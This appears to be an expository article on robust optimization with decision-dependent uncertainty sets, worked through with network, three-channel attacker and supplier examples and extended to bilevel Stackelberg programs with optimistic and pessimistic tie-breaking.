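# Decision-Dependent Uncertainty Sets: Robust Optimization Against Adversaries Who Respond

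## Worst-case optimization and why the set of threats may depend on the decision

Robust optimization is a method for making decisions when some of the relevant numbers are unknown. The decision-maker specifies an uncertainty set, which contains all the values of those numbers that the decision has to withstand, and then picks the decision whose worst result over that set is least bad. Usually the set is fixed beforehand, regardless of the decision. In decision-dependent robust optimization, the set can change with the decision. For example, a city that reinforces a bridge faces a different set of bad outcomes from one that does nothing.

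### Choosing against the worst case

Let $x$ stand for the decision, $u$ for the unknown quantities and $\ell(x,u)$ for the resulting loss. With a fixed uncertainty set $U$ the robust problem is

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \max_{u \in U}\ \ell(x,u),$$

where $X$ holds the decisions on offer. For one given $x$, the inner maximum is the largest loss that any $u$ in $U$ can produce. The outer minimum compares these figures across all $x$ and takes the smallest.

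The main alternative, stochastic optimization, typically minimizes an average loss, which requires the probability distribution of $u$ or an estimate of it. Robust optimization requires only the set $U$. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, list three assumptions behind the basic version. The decision must take a definite value before the data are known, the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside $U$, and no constraint may be violated for any data in $U$. The second assumption matters a good deal when the threat is a person, because a robust solution carries no guarantee against an attack that the modeller left out of $U$.

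So a modeller wants a large set, but a very large one leads to timid and expensive decisions. Soyster's original formulation of 1973 let every unknown quantity hit its worst value at once, which for many purposes is far too gloomy. A budgeted set is the best-known remedy. It caps each deviation and also caps their total. For uncertain costs $c_i$ with normal values $\bar c_i$ and largest possible increases $\hat c_i$, it reads

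$$c_i = \bar c_i + \delta_i \hat c_i, \qquad 0 \le \delta_i \le 1, \qquad \sum_i \delta_i \le \Gamma .$$

*A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) explains $\Gamma$ as a limit on how many costs can reach their worst values at the same time. If $\Gamma = 0$, every cost stays normal, and if $\Gamma$ equals the number of costs, they can all peak together.

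*Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) gives a small example of finding the shortest route from A to B through a network. Any link may turn out up to 50% longer than its nominal length, with a total budget of one that can go to a single link or be split among several. The nominally shortest route, A–C–B, has links of 31 and 64, for a total of 95. In the worst case, the longer link grows by half and the route's length rises to 127. A detour of five shorter links has a nominal length of 97.4, but its longest link is only 25.5, so its worst-case length is 110.15. Robust optimization selects the detour because it is almost 17 units shorter in the worst case, although it is nominally 2.4 units longer.

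The inner maximum can be described as the move of an opponent, usually called the follower, who sees the leader's choice and responds to it. These terms belong to bilevel optimization, the study of problems in which a second player solves their own optimization problem. In *Connections between Robust and Bilevel Optimization*, Goerigk, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) point out that the follower in robust optimization is usually a device for modelling how the unknown quantities turn out, rather than a person, and that its only objective is to harm the leader. Real attackers often have other goals, such as money, and bilevel programs are the more general tool for modelling them.

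The answer depends on who moves first. In an example from Gorissen and colleagues, the leader maximizes $y_1 + y_2$, while $a_1 y_1 \le 1$ and $a_2 y_2 \le 1$ must hold for every point $(a_1, a_2)$ in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. A leader who commits first must guard against both $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 1$, although no single point of the disc has both, and can get no more than 2. If the opponent had to reveal its point first, its most damaging choice would be $a_1 = a_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$, and the leader would get $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83.

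### The adversary already reacts when the set is fixed

An adversary can respond to the decision even when the uncertainty set is fixed, because the worst value of $u$ in the set can depend on the decision. Newcomers often miss this and suppose that any adversary who responds requires a decision-dependent set. The phrase "the worst-case scenario" encourages the mistake by suggesting that one value of $u$ is worst for every decision. Gorissen and colleagues call the statement that robust optimization "optimizes for the worst case" too vague. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) describes the approach more carefully, as considering the worst outcome associated with each decision.

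In the network above, the worst case for A–C–B stretches the link from C to B. The detour does not use that link, so stretching it would use up budget without affecting the detour, and the worst case for the detour stretches a different link. The set $U$ is the same for both routes. In a toy problem from *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2021), the worst $u$ also changes with the decision while the set stays fixed. It is (1.15, 1.99) for one inferior decision, (1.99, 1.15) for another, and (1.73, 1.73) for the best decision.

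What a decision-dependent set adds is that the follower's options change too. Write $V(x) = \max_{u \in U(x)} \ell(x,u)$ for the worst-case loss of decision $x$. If the leader switches from $x$ to $x'$, the worst-case loss changes by

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(x') - V(x) =\ & \Big[\max_{u \in U(x)} \ell(x',u) - \max_{u \in U(x)} \ell(x,u)\Big] \\
+\ & \Big[\max_{u \in U(x')} \ell(x',u) - \max_{u \in U(x)} \ell(x',u)\Big].
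\end{aligned}
$$

In the top line, the options stay the same and the follower chooses again among them. In the bottom line, the decision stays at $x'$ and the new options replace the old ones. If the set is fixed, the bottom line is zero and only the top line remains.

Both effects appear in the network. Switching from A–C–B to the detour lowers the worst case by 16.85, all of it from the top line. Nohadani and Sharma then allow the planner to protect one link, which lowers the cap on that link's deviation from 1 to 0.2. The best plan is now a third route, A–E–C–B, with links of 15.3, 16 and 64 and protection on the longest. Without protection, this route has a worst case of 127.3. With protection, the follower can put only 0.2 of the budget on the longest link, which adds 6.4, and puts the other 0.8 on the link of length 16, which also adds 6.4. The total is 108.1, better than the detour.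 Protection therefore lowers this route's worst case by 19.2, all of it from the bottom line.

Protecting the long link prevented 25.6 units of damage there, but the follower used the spare budget to do 6.4 units of additional damage elsewhere. The net benefit was therefore 19.2 units, and a planner who counted only the damage prevented on the long link would have overstated it by a third.

The same network can also be described with a fixed uncertainty set. The follower may try any deviation up to 1 on any link, but the loss function ignores whatever exceeds 0.2 on a protected link. The follower gains nothing by using budget on the excess, so the worst case is again 108.1. Decision dependence is therefore partly a modelling choice. Hellemo, Barton and Tomasgard (2018), in *Decision-dependent probabilities in stochastic programs with recourse*, make a similar observation about a dam. The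 dam's design does not affect how much water flows down the river, so the modeller can keep the inflow independent of the design and let the design enter through the dam's resistance. It is also legitimate to treat "the dam breaks" as the uncertain event, in which case its probability depends on the design.

Using $U(x)$ is still worthwhile, mostly because it keeps the loss simple and puts the assumption about what the adversary can still do in one place, where other people can inspect and dispute it. Where the translation into a fixed set is awkward, $U(x)$ may also be the only practical way to write the problem.

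### Three things called "decision-dependent"

Under decision-dependent uncertainty, a decision can change what can happen, how likely it is, or what the decision-maker knows when they act. These three effects call for different mathematics. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, distinguish decisions that affect when uncertainty resolves from those that affect its probability distribution, and add that the set of possible outcomes may depend on the decision in either case.

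Protecting a link changes what can happen. A deviation of 0.9 was possible before and is impossible afterwards, and $U(x)$ records exactly this.

When a shop raises a price, high demand becomes less likely, though every level of demand that was possible before may still be possible. Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, handle such cases with an ambiguity set, which is a set of probability distributions any of which may be the true one. The set depends on the decision, and they choose the decision that minimizes the worst expected loss over its set.

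A decision-maker must pay for a test well to learn how much oil a reservoir holds, but drilling it does not change the amount, as Hellemo and colleagues say of this example. Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2020) give further examples in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, such as a company that learns the outcome of a clinical trial only by running it, or a factory that learns a product's production cost only by making the product. They state that models with decision-dependent uncertainty sets do not apply to such problems because those models leave out the decision-maker's control over what information is available.

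That seems right, although Nohadani and Sharma offer extra medical tests as an example of a decision that shrinks an uncertainty set. The two positions are compatible because decisions in Nohadani and Sharma's model do not adapt to what the uncertain quantities turn out to be. The modeller can assume that a test will narrow the range, but must specify in advance what range will remain. A doctor who reads the result before choosing the treatment faces a problem with more stages.

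Chen, German and colleagues (2026), in *Robust decision-dependent information discovery is harder than robust optimization*, write that longer game out for problems with uncertain costs and a budgeted set:

$$\min_{Q}\ \max_{\mu}\ \min_{Y}\ \max_{\xi}\ \sum_{i \in Y} (c_i + \xi_i).$$

The decision-maker first chooses a group $Q$ of items whose costs it will look up. The adversary then sets the cost increases $\mu$ for those items, using part of its budget. After seeing these costs, the decision-maker selects the items $Y$ to buy, and the adversary spends the rest of its budget on the items that nobody looked up. Chen and colleagues prove that deciding whether the decision-maker can keep the cost below a given threshold is NP-complete, even when the task is only to choose two items from a list, so no fast general method exists unless P equals NP. By contrast, the ordinary robust problem with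 a budgeted set is no harder than the same problem without uncertainty. In the two-item case, the worst-case cost is easy to compute for any one $Q$, but choosing the best $Q$ is hard because the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of items. Chen and colleagues do give a fast method for when all the possible cost increases are equal.

A decision can combine these effects. Drilling a well provides information about an oil reservoir, but some drilling techniques risk leaks between layers of rock that make part of the oil unrecoverable. Hellemo and colleagues proposed a separate class for problems that combine decision-dependent probabilities with decision-dependent information, and in 2018 they knew of no work on it. *A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a costly learning decision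 controls the variance of demand.

### Where the idea came from

The early work was in stochastic programming, the probabilistic branch of the field, and its central cases concerned information. In 1998, Jonsbråten and co-authors considered a manufacturer who learns what a product costs to make only by deciding to make it. Hellemo and colleagues later read that work's problems as being about when information arrives, while Luo and Mehrotra describe it as a study of probability distributions that depend on the decision. In 2006, Dupačová's *Optimization under Exogenous and Endogenous Uncertainty* distinguished exogenous uncertainty, which decisions do not affect, from endogenous uncertainty, which they bring about.

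Sets that depend on the decision had meanwhile appeared in a different literature, without an adversary. A semi-infinite program has finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints, one for each point $y$ of some set $Y$. In a generalized semi-infinite program, the set $Y(x)$ depends on the decision $x$. *Generalized Semi-Infinite Programming*, a paper by Still from around 2000, takes one example from robotics. An engineer wants the largest simple region of accelerations, such as a ball, that a robot can achieve everywhere in its operating range, and so chooses the region over which the constraints must hold. Goerigk and colleagues note that such programs are equivalent to robust problems with decision-dependent sets.

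Two of Still's small examples show what can go wrong when the set depends on the decision. In the first, $x_2 \le y$ must hold for every $y$ that is at least $x_1$ and at least $-x_1$. Everything here is linear, yet the condition reduces to $x_2 \le |x_1|$. The points (1, 1) and (−1, 1) satisfy it but the point halfway between them does not, so the feasible region is not convex and many standard algorithms lose their guarantees. In the second, the set $Y(x)$ is empty for every $x$ except zero. An empty set imposes no constraint, so every $x$ except zero is acceptable, and the problem of minimizing $x^2$ has no solution. Similarly, if a modeller of threats accidentally writes a set that is empty for some decision, the model will treat that decision as perfectly safe. Still also shows that, under a regularity condition on the constraints defining $Y(x)$, a generalized program can be rewritten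 as an ordinary one with a fixed set, which generalizes the rewriting trick from the network.

Within robust optimization itself, an early case came from computing. In *Robust Software Partitioning with Multiple Instantiation*, Spacey and co-authors (2012) assigned pieces of a program to processors and specialist hardware to minimize its run time. They found that placing copies of the same piece in more than one location made the program faster still. With copies, however, the run time depends on the order in which the pieces execute, which nobody knows when choosing the assignment. They treated the order as uncertain, with an uncertainty set that depends on the assignment, and reformulated the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers) of moderate size.

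Michael Poss came to the idea from statistics, through a probabilistic guarantee that is part of the appeal of budgeted sets. If the deviations are independent and symmetric, a suitable $\Gamma$ keeps the chance of exceeding the computed cost below a chosen $\varepsilon$. The simplest bound gives $\Gamma = \sqrt{-2 n \ln \varepsilon}$ for $n$ uncertain costs, or about 24.5 for a network with 100 links and $\varepsilon$ at 5%. But if a route uses only ten links, a budget of 24.5 does not limit the deviations, since all ten can peak together. Poss (2013), in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, lets the budget depend on the number of items the solution uses, which gives about 7.7 for the ten-link route and preserves the guarantee. *Robust combinatorial optimization with variable budgeted uncertainty* introduced this device, which cut the price of robustness, the extra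 cost of being safe, by 18% on average in knapsack problems. The later *cost uncertainty* paper reports savings in total cost from under 1% to 40% on routing and network-design problems. In this model, a shorter route shrinks the set because fewer costs matter and a smaller budget covers them, not because the choice makes the other links less uncertain.

Nohadani and Sharma (2018) give the general treatment. They let $x$ shift the boundaries of any uncertainty set described by linear inequalities, and they prove that the resulting problem is NP-complete, whereas ordinary robust linear programs with such sets are tractable. They also introduce the term "proactive uncertainty control", which is useful for describing a defender who spends resources now to face a smaller set later.

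Even so, Lefebvre and colleagues describe decision-dependent uncertainty as less mature in robust optimization than in stochastic programming. They credit Oliver Stein with the first published remark, in 2013, on how closely robust and bilevel problems resemble each other. The two research communities had little contact until a 2022 workshop at Dagstuhl, which led to the systematic comparison by Goerigk and colleagues.

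## Writing an uncertainty set that depends on the decision

A decision-dependent uncertainty set specifies, for every decision $x$, what the follower can still do. Most published models describe this with linear inequalities, but they differ in which part of the inequalities depends on $x$. That choice determines whether a follower who finds one option blocked can switch to another.

### Limits that move

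The general form is a polyhedron whose right-hand side depends on the decision:

$$U(x) = \{\,u : D u \le d + \Delta x\,\}.$$

Each row is one limit on the unknown quantities. The matrix $D$ gives the weight of each quantity in the limit, $d$ gives the limit's value if the leader does nothing, and $\Delta$ gives how far each decision moves it. A negative entry in $\Delta$ tightens a limit and a positive entry loosens it. Nohadani and Sharma suggest estimating $\Delta$ from data or from the context of the application. *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) also lets decisions taken at later stages alter the set.

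In the road network of the previous section, each link has a limit $u_e \le 1$, and the total is also limited to 1. Protecting a link adds $-0.8$ to the right-hand side of that link's row, which lowers its limit to 0.2, and leaves the row for the total unchanged. Decisions therefore shift the faces of the polyhedron without changing their angles. This form can express a lower limit on a link's deviation, but it cannot express that a deviation on the link now uses twice as much of the budget, because that would require $D$ to depend on $x$.

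The commonest special case lowers the caps item by item:

$$U(x) = \{\,u : D u \le d,\ \ 0 \le u_i \le v_i + r_i(1 - x_i)\,\}.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the leader protects item $i$ and 0 otherwise, $v_i$ is the cap that remains after protection, and $r_i$ is the extra deviation possible without protection. In the network, $v_i = 0.2$ and $r_i = 0.8$. This form suits measures that each target one item, such as strengthening one road or measuring one quantity more precisely.

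Protection usually has a cost, which the leader adds to the objective. In the network example, protecting one link lowered the best achievable worst case from 110.15, for the detour, to 108.1. (Nohadani and Sharma's text gives 108.5, but the lengths in their table add up to 108.1.) They call the gap between the robust and the nominal optimum the price of robustness, here 110.15 − 95 = 15.15. The amount that protection recovers is the benefit of interaction, here 2.05. Protection improves the worst case of the route A–E–C–B by 19.2, but the benefit is smaller because a planner without protection would take the detour instead of that route. If protection costs more than 2.05, the planner should refuse it and take the detour.

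Nohadani and Sharma repeated the exercise on random networks of 20 to 50 nodes, with weaker protection that lowers a cap only from 1 to 0.8. In networks of 30 nodes with a total budget of 12, protection improved the average result only when it cost about 4 or less per link. Lefebvre and colleagues, using protection of the same strength, also found that the result depended sharply on cost. The optimal plan protected almost every link on the chosen route at a cost of 1 and none at a cost of 5. As the budget grows from zero, routes with more but shorter links become attractive. Once the budget is large enough to stretch every link on a route by half, splitting the journey into short links no longer helps, and the nominally shortest route is best again.

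### An invented example with three channels

The following example is invented, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. An attacker can use three channels, A, B and C, which do damage of 10, 8 and 3 per unit of attack. The total attack is at most 1. The defender can harden one channel, which lowers its cap from 1 to 0.2:

$$U(x) = \{\,u \ge 0 : u_A + u_B + u_C \le 1,\ \ u_i \le 1 - 0.8\,x_i\,\}.$$

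The attacker here wants only to do as much damage as possible, an assumption that real attackers may not satisfy.

| Hardened channel | Worst attack | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 on A | 10 |
| A | 0.2 on A, 0.8 on B | 8.4 |
| B | 1 on A | 10 |
| C | 1 on A | 10 |

A defender who hardens A and assumes that the attack stays there expects damage of 2, but 0.8 of the attack moves to B and does another 6.4. If $k$ is the cap on A after hardening, the worst case is $10k + 8(1-k) = 8 + 2k$. Each unit of attack driven from A to B reduces the damage by only 2, the difference in damage per unit between the two channels, so even a perfect defence of A cannot bring the damage below 8.

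A fixed set with all caps at 1 has the opposite problem. It gives 10 for every choice, so hardening anything appears to have no benefit.

Ranking the measures by their separate effects can also mislead a defender, who would never fund B because hardening it alone does not reduce the damage. Once A is hard, however, hardening B as well reduces the damage from 8.4 to 5.4, because the attacker has to put 0.6 into the weak channel C. That reduction of 3.0 is nearly twice the 1.6 from hardening A alone.

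Ties like the one between B and C are common in worst-case models. Bomze and Gabl (2022), in *Uncertainty Preferences in Robust Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, give an example of a traveller who can influence the uncertainty on some of three roads before picking one. The best plans lead to travel times of 3 to 4, 2 to 4, and 1 to 4. All have a worst case of 4, but the first is the most predictable and the last has the best possible outcome. Bomze and Gabl propose letting the decision-maker state such secondary preferences. They caution that this makes sense only if the set describes things that may really happen. Some modellers build sets as a mathematical device for handling a risk measure, and the best point of such a set may mean nothing.

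### Partial protection and forced spending

Hardening is rarely all or nothing. Ley, Marx and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Optimization Under Controllable Uncertainty*, let the leader narrow the range of each unknown quantity continuously, at a cost. Each $u_i$ starts with the range from 0 to 1, and spending $x_i$ shrinks that range towards a point $p_i$:

$$\phi^{\ell}(x_i)\,p_i \ \le\ u_i \ \le\ 1 - \phi^{u}(x_i)\,(1 - p_i).$$

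The functions $\phi^{\ell}$ and $\phi^{u}$ take values from 0 (no effect) to at most 1 (full effect). If $p_i = 0.5$ and both functions equal 0.5, the range becomes 0.25 to 0.75.

Ley and colleagues offer a few shapes for these functions. Under the proportional one, $\min\{x, 1\}$, each unit of money buys the same reduction until nothing is left to reduce. Under $x/(x+1)$, spending 1 removes half of the avoidable range, spending 3 removes three quarters, and spending 9 removes nine tenths. Returns diminish, and the uncertainty never fully disappears, so this shape is probably the better default for a defence that attackers can always get round with enough work. But if the modeller leaves the cost of this spending out of the model, no optimal decision exists, because spending a little more always helps.

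Because of the lower limit, it can be worth paying to control a price that the buyer does not intend to pay. One of Ley and colleagues' examples amounts to buying a good from one of two suppliers, who charge $3 + 4u_1$ and $1 + 4u_2$, with $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$. The buyer sees the prices before buying. If the buyer does nothing beforehand, the adversary sets $u_1 = 0.25$ and $u_2 = 0.75$, and both suppliers charge 4. For a fee of 0.5, the buyer can fix $u_1$ at 0.5. The first supplier then charges 5, so the buyer never uses it, but fixing $u_1$ uses up half of the adversary's budget, and the second supplier can charge no more than 3. Including the fee, the worst-case total falls from 4 to 3.5.

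Ley and colleagues call this budget deflection. They say it may be necessary for correct modelling if the adversary is a real agent with a budget that investment can directly influence, but that it is an artefact if the uncertainty comes from random events. Even with a real adversary, investment does not always have that influence. A convincing decoy may make an attacker waste effort, but a stronger lock on one door does not force a burglar to spend time on it. Setting $\phi^{\ell}$ to zero removes the effect and is the safer choice for most defences against people. In the supplier example it also removes the whole saving, since the best achievable cost goes back to 4.

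Lower limits can also accidentally make the uncertainty set empty, so that a decision looks perfectly safe. This happens, for example, if $u_i \ge 0.5$ is required for three items but their total can be at most 1. Ley and colleagues prevent this by requiring that the lower limits never add up to more than the budget.

### Changing the total

Instead of the individual caps, a decision may change how much the follower can do altogether. Lefebvre and colleagues write this as

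$$U(x) = \{\,u \in [0,1]^n : f^\top u \le b + w^\top x\,\},$$

where $f_i$ is the amount of budget that a deviation in item $i$ uses up, $b$ is the basic budget, and $w_i \ge 0$ is the extra budget that comes with choosing item $i$. The leader cannot protect any single item, and everything it chooses adds to its exposure. The form suits a decision about how much to put at risk, such as how many assets to hold or how many services to run. It originated with Poss (2013), whose budget grows with the number of chosen items.

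If $w$ has negative entries, a decision can also shrink the total. In the three-channel example, suppose a measure cuts the total attack from 1 to 0.8 and leaves every cap alone. The worst case is then an attack of 0.8 on A, which causes damage of 8. This cut of a fifth in the total does better than hardening A, which removes four fifths of what the attacker can do there, because the attacker can avoid a hardened channel by using another, while the smaller total applies on every channel.

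A decision can also enlarge the set, which a model with only defensive measures leaves out. Bomze and Gabl mention caps of the form $u_i \le 1 + 0.5\,x_i$, which rise when the leader acts. Suppose the defender in the three-channel example is considering a new service that would open a fourth channel with damage of 12. The channel's cap is 0 if the service stays closed and 1 if it opens, so opening it raises the worst case from 10 to 12. A fixed set gives the same worst case for both choices. That worst case is 12 if the set includes the fourth channel, which overstates the damage with the service closed, and 10 if it doesn't, which understates the damage with the service open.

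### Threats that a decision removes

Some threats either happen or do not. A bridge is passable or it is not, and a software patch may close a hole completely. For such cases Lefebvre and colleagues use a discrete set:

$$U(x) = \{\,u \in \{0,1\}^n : \textstyle\sum_i u_i \le \Gamma,\ \ u_i \le 1 - x_i\,\}.$$

The follower picks at most $\Gamma$ threats from those the leader has not removed. If the attacker in the three-channel example had to put everything into one channel, removing A would leave damage of 8.

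A partial cap does not work in this form. If $u_A$ can only be 0 or 1, the constraint $u_A \le 0.99$ forces it to be 0, just as $u_A \le 0.2$ does, so the model treats a defence that barely works as perfect. Lefebvre and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming full protection or none. Where protection is partial but attacks are discrete, the modeller can keep the threat in the uncertainty set and reduce the damage it does.

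Other unknown quantities exist only if the leader makes a particular choice. Lappas and Gounaris, in *The Use of Decision-dependent Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, give the example of a chemical process that the planner decides not to run, whose yield then has no physical meaning. They attach an on/off indicator to each unknown quantity:

$$U(x) = \{\,u : H\,(m(x) \circ u) \le d + \Delta x,\ \ u^{L} \le u \le u^{U}\,\}.$$

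The vector $m(x)$ has a 1 for each quantity that exists under decision $x$ and a 0 for each that does not, and $\circ$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A quantity that does not exist therefore does not count toward the shared limits. Because the indicators change the coefficients, this form can tilt the faces of a polyhedron as well as slide them.

Leaving a meaningless quantity in the set can do real damage if the quantities share a budget. At the highest level of uncertainty that Lappas and Gounaris consider, the yield of a process may lie anywhere between 70% and 130% of normal in any one period, but its average over ten periods must be at least 77.5%. Suppose that normal yield is the same in every period and that the process runs in eight periods and stands idle in two. A fixed set assigns yields to the idle periods as well. If those yields are 130%, the ten-period average is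 82% even when all eight real yields are 70%, so the limit on the average no longer protects the planner from that worst case. If the average covers only the eight periods in which the process runs, their yields must average at least 77.5%.

Lappas and Gounaris compared decision-dependent and fixed uncertainty sets in three planning problems, counting the best profit without uncertainty as 100. At the highest level of uncertainty, the worst-case profit in a factory-expansion problem was 79 with the decision-dependent set and 44 with the fixed one. It was 60 and 41 in an offshore oil problem, and 54 and 36 in a clinical-trial planning problem. The gaps were also wide at the lowest level of uncertainty, where the worst-case profits in the factory problem were 90 and 71.

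### Adding sets together

A further option is to give each choice its own uncertainty set and add up the sets of the choices that the leader makes:

$$U(x) = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_i x_i u^i : u^i \in U_i\Big\}.$$

This is a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one point from each set. Luo and Mehrotra describe a scheduling model of this type by Vujanic and co-authors (2016), in which the range of possible finishing times for a task depends on when the task starts. A task that takes two to three hours and starts at nine will finish between eleven and noon, and starting at ten moves that range an hour later. If a second task of one to four hours follows, the two together take three to seven hours, so the range widens from one hour to four.

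The worst case of a sum is the sum of the worst cases, at least when the loss is linear, because the follower doesn't have to choose between components. Suppose that each channel in the three-channel example had its own attacker, who could launch one full unit of attack on that channel only. The worst case would be 10 + 8 + 3 = 21, and hardening A would lower it to 13, a saving of 8 that the defender did not get in full under the shared budget. Sums therefore suit separate risks that cannot substitute for one another, such as delays in unrelated tasks. For a single attacker who divides limited effort among several openings, a sum overstates both the total damage and the benefit of closing one opening. To choose between these descriptions, the modeller needs evidence about whether attackers can switch targets.

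### Overcaution and false assurance

Nohadani and Sharma argue that decision-dependent sets make robust optimization less overcautious, and the results above support this. A fixed set has to cover everything that could happen under any decision, so the leader guards against threats that its actual decision rules out.

A set that shrinks too readily gives false assurance. *On Decision-Dependent Uncertainties in Power Systems with High-Share Renewables* (2025) requires $U(x)$ to describe the possible outcomes at a certain level of confidence for any given $x$. This condition is hard to meet for a new defence, because all the existing data predate its use. The modeller may have good evidence about $U(x)$ for the current decision but little for the one under consideration.

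How serious this is depends on why the set shrinks. When Lappas and Gounaris drop the yield of an idle process, they give up no protection, because that yield could not have done any harm. Poss's smaller budget for solutions with few items keeps its probabilistic guarantee only if the deviations are independent and symmetric, and an attacker who coordinates them violates both conditions. When a modeller lowers a cap because a defence is supposed to work, the only justification for the lower cap is an empirical estimate of how well the defence works.

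Suppose the model assumes that hardening A in the three-channel example lowers its cap to 0.2, but the cap only falls to 0.6. The attacker then puts 0.6 into A and 0.4 into B, and the damage is 9.2 instead of the predicted 8.4. Hardening still reduces the damage, but only by half as much as predicted. If hardening costs the equivalent of 1 unit of damage, the predicted total is 9.4, which is better than the 10 from doing nothing. The true total is 10.2, so the defender would have done better not to harden A.

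Ley and colleagues prove that assuming weaker effects of protection never lowers a model's optimal cost, so overstating a defence can only lower the promised cost or leave it unchanged. Comparing many defences makes the problem worse instead of cancelling the errors out, because the minimization tends to select the defence the modeller has overrated most. A fixed set avoids this problem because its answer of 10 holds for every cap on A between 0 and 1, but it does not help in choosing a channel.

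A modeller who is unsure of a cap can calculate how low it would have to be for the defence to be worthwhile. If hardening A costs $h$, it is worthwhile when $8 + 2k + h < 10$, that is, when $k < 1 - h/2$. At a cost of 1, the cap has to be below 0.5. Judging whether a defence stops more than half of the attacks on a channel is usually easier than estimating the exact share. If the evidence is too weak to judge even that, the defender has no sound basis for buying the defence.

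## Deciding whether the attacker has aims of its own: bilevel and Stackelberg programs

In the three-channel example so far, the attacker has wanted only to do as much damage as possible. Suppose instead that it wants something for itself, such as money, and gains 2, 6 and 5 per unit of attack on channels A, B and C. As before, the damage per unit is 10, 8 and 3, the total attack is at most 1, and the defender can harden one channel, which lowers that channel's cap to 0.2.

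This attacker puts everything into B if it can. If the defender hardens B, the attacker earns most by putting 0.2 into B and 0.8 into C, its second choice. It then earns 5.2, and the defender loses 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0.

| Hardened channel | Attack that earns the most | Damage from that attack | Worst-case damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 on B | 8 | 10 |
| A | 1 on B | 8 | 8.4 |
| B | 0.2 on B, 0.8 on C | 4.0 | 10 |
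| C | 1 on B | 8 | 10 |

The worst-case solution is to harden A, which achieves nothing here because this attacker never intended to use A. Hardening B halves the damage. But if the defender is wrong about the attacker's aims and the attacker does want to do damage, it will move to A and cause damage of 10, the same as if the defender had done nothing.

### Best responses and ties

A bilevel program gives the follower an objective of its own. Write $g(x,u)$ for the follower's gain and

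$$S(x) = \arg\max_{u \in U(x)} g(x,u)$$

for the set of its best responses to $x$. Game theorists call the same arrangement a Stackelberg game, after the economist whose work in the 1930s Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) name as the origin of bilevel programming. In the standard example, one firm announces how much it will produce, and a second firm then chooses the output that is most profitable for itself.

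If the follower always has exactly one best response, the leader simply minimizes the loss that this response causes. If several responses tie, the problem has no definite meaning until the modeller says how the follower chooses among them. The two usual answers are

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \min_{u \in S(x)} \ell(x,u) \quad \text{(optimistic)}, \qquad \min_{x \in X}\ \max_{u \in S(x)} \ell(x,u) \quad \text{(pessimistic)}.$$

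*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes the optimistic follower as collaborative and the pessimistic one as adversarial. Both descriptions apply only when the follower has several responses that are equally good for it. A pessimistic follower never gives up any gain of its own to hurt the leader, which distinguishes it from the adversary in robust optimization.

Ties in the attacker's gains can change the defender's decision. Suppose the attacker's gain on A is 5, the same as on C. If the defender hardens B, the attacker earns 5.2 whether the spare 0.8 goes to C or to A, but the damage is 4.0 if it goes to C and 9.6 if it goes to A. The defender hardens B under the optimistic program, but under the pessimistic program does not and accepts damage of 8.

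Optimization researchers have mostly studied the optimistic version because, according to Som and colleagues, it is easier to handle. It is hard for a defender to justify, since an indifferent attacker has no reason to choose the option the defender prefers. An exception is a defender who can break the tie. If the defender can pay $t$ to lower the attacker's gain on A by $t$, any positive $t$ makes C strictly more attractive, and the total cost of $4 + t$ can be brought as close to the optimistic value of 4 as the defender likes.

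The same example shows why a pessimistic program may have no solution. For any positive payment, a smaller positive one is better, but a payment of zero restores the tie and raises the cost of hardening B to 9.6. Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, note that it is very easy to find pessimistic problems that have no solution even though their optimistic versions do. In practice the defender would make some small payment, provided the attacker notices such a small difference. The next section discusses that condition.

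Some models take a weighted average of the optimistic and pessimistic values. With equal weights, hardening B in the tied example scores 6.8, which is better than the alternatives' score of 8. A follower could also break ties in the leader's favor after one of the leader's decisions and against the leader after another. Som and colleagues give a small game in which this behavior leads to an equilibrium that neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic program selects.

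### From a robust problem to a bilevel program

Goerigk and colleagues work out how to translate between the two kinds of model. They start from a robust problem in which the uncertainty appears in the constraints:

$$\min_x\ H(x) \quad \text{s.t.} \quad h_i(x,u_i) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } u_i \in U_i(x) \text{ and every } i.$$

An uncertain loss fits this form if the leader minimizes an extra variable $t$ subject to $\ell(x,u) - t \le 0$. Their first theorem replaces the words "for all" with a follower who tries to violate the constraints by as much as possible:

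$$\min_{x,u}\ H(x) \quad \text{s.t.} \quad h_i(x,u_i) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad u \in \arg\max_{v_i \in U_i(x)} \sum_i h_i(x,v_i).$$

If the follower's best attempt does not break a constraint, no other point of the set does. With A hardened in the three-channel example, the most damage the follower can do is 8.4, so the leader must set $t$ to at least 8.4. The program's optimistic treatment of ties does not affect the result, because tied responses violate each constraint by the same amount.

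Each constraint needs its own copy of the unknown quantities. In the disc example from the first section, the constraints are $a_1 y_1 \le 1$ and $a_2 y_2 \le 1$. If a single follower picks one point of the disc to maximize the sum of the two violations, then against $y_1 = y_2 = \sqrt{2}$ it picks $a_1 = a_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$. This breaks neither constraint, so the leader wrongly concludes that $y_1 + y_2$ can reach 2.83. With two copies, the follower picks $a_1 = 1$ for the first constraint and $a_2 = 1$ for the second, and the leader gets the correct maximum of 2.

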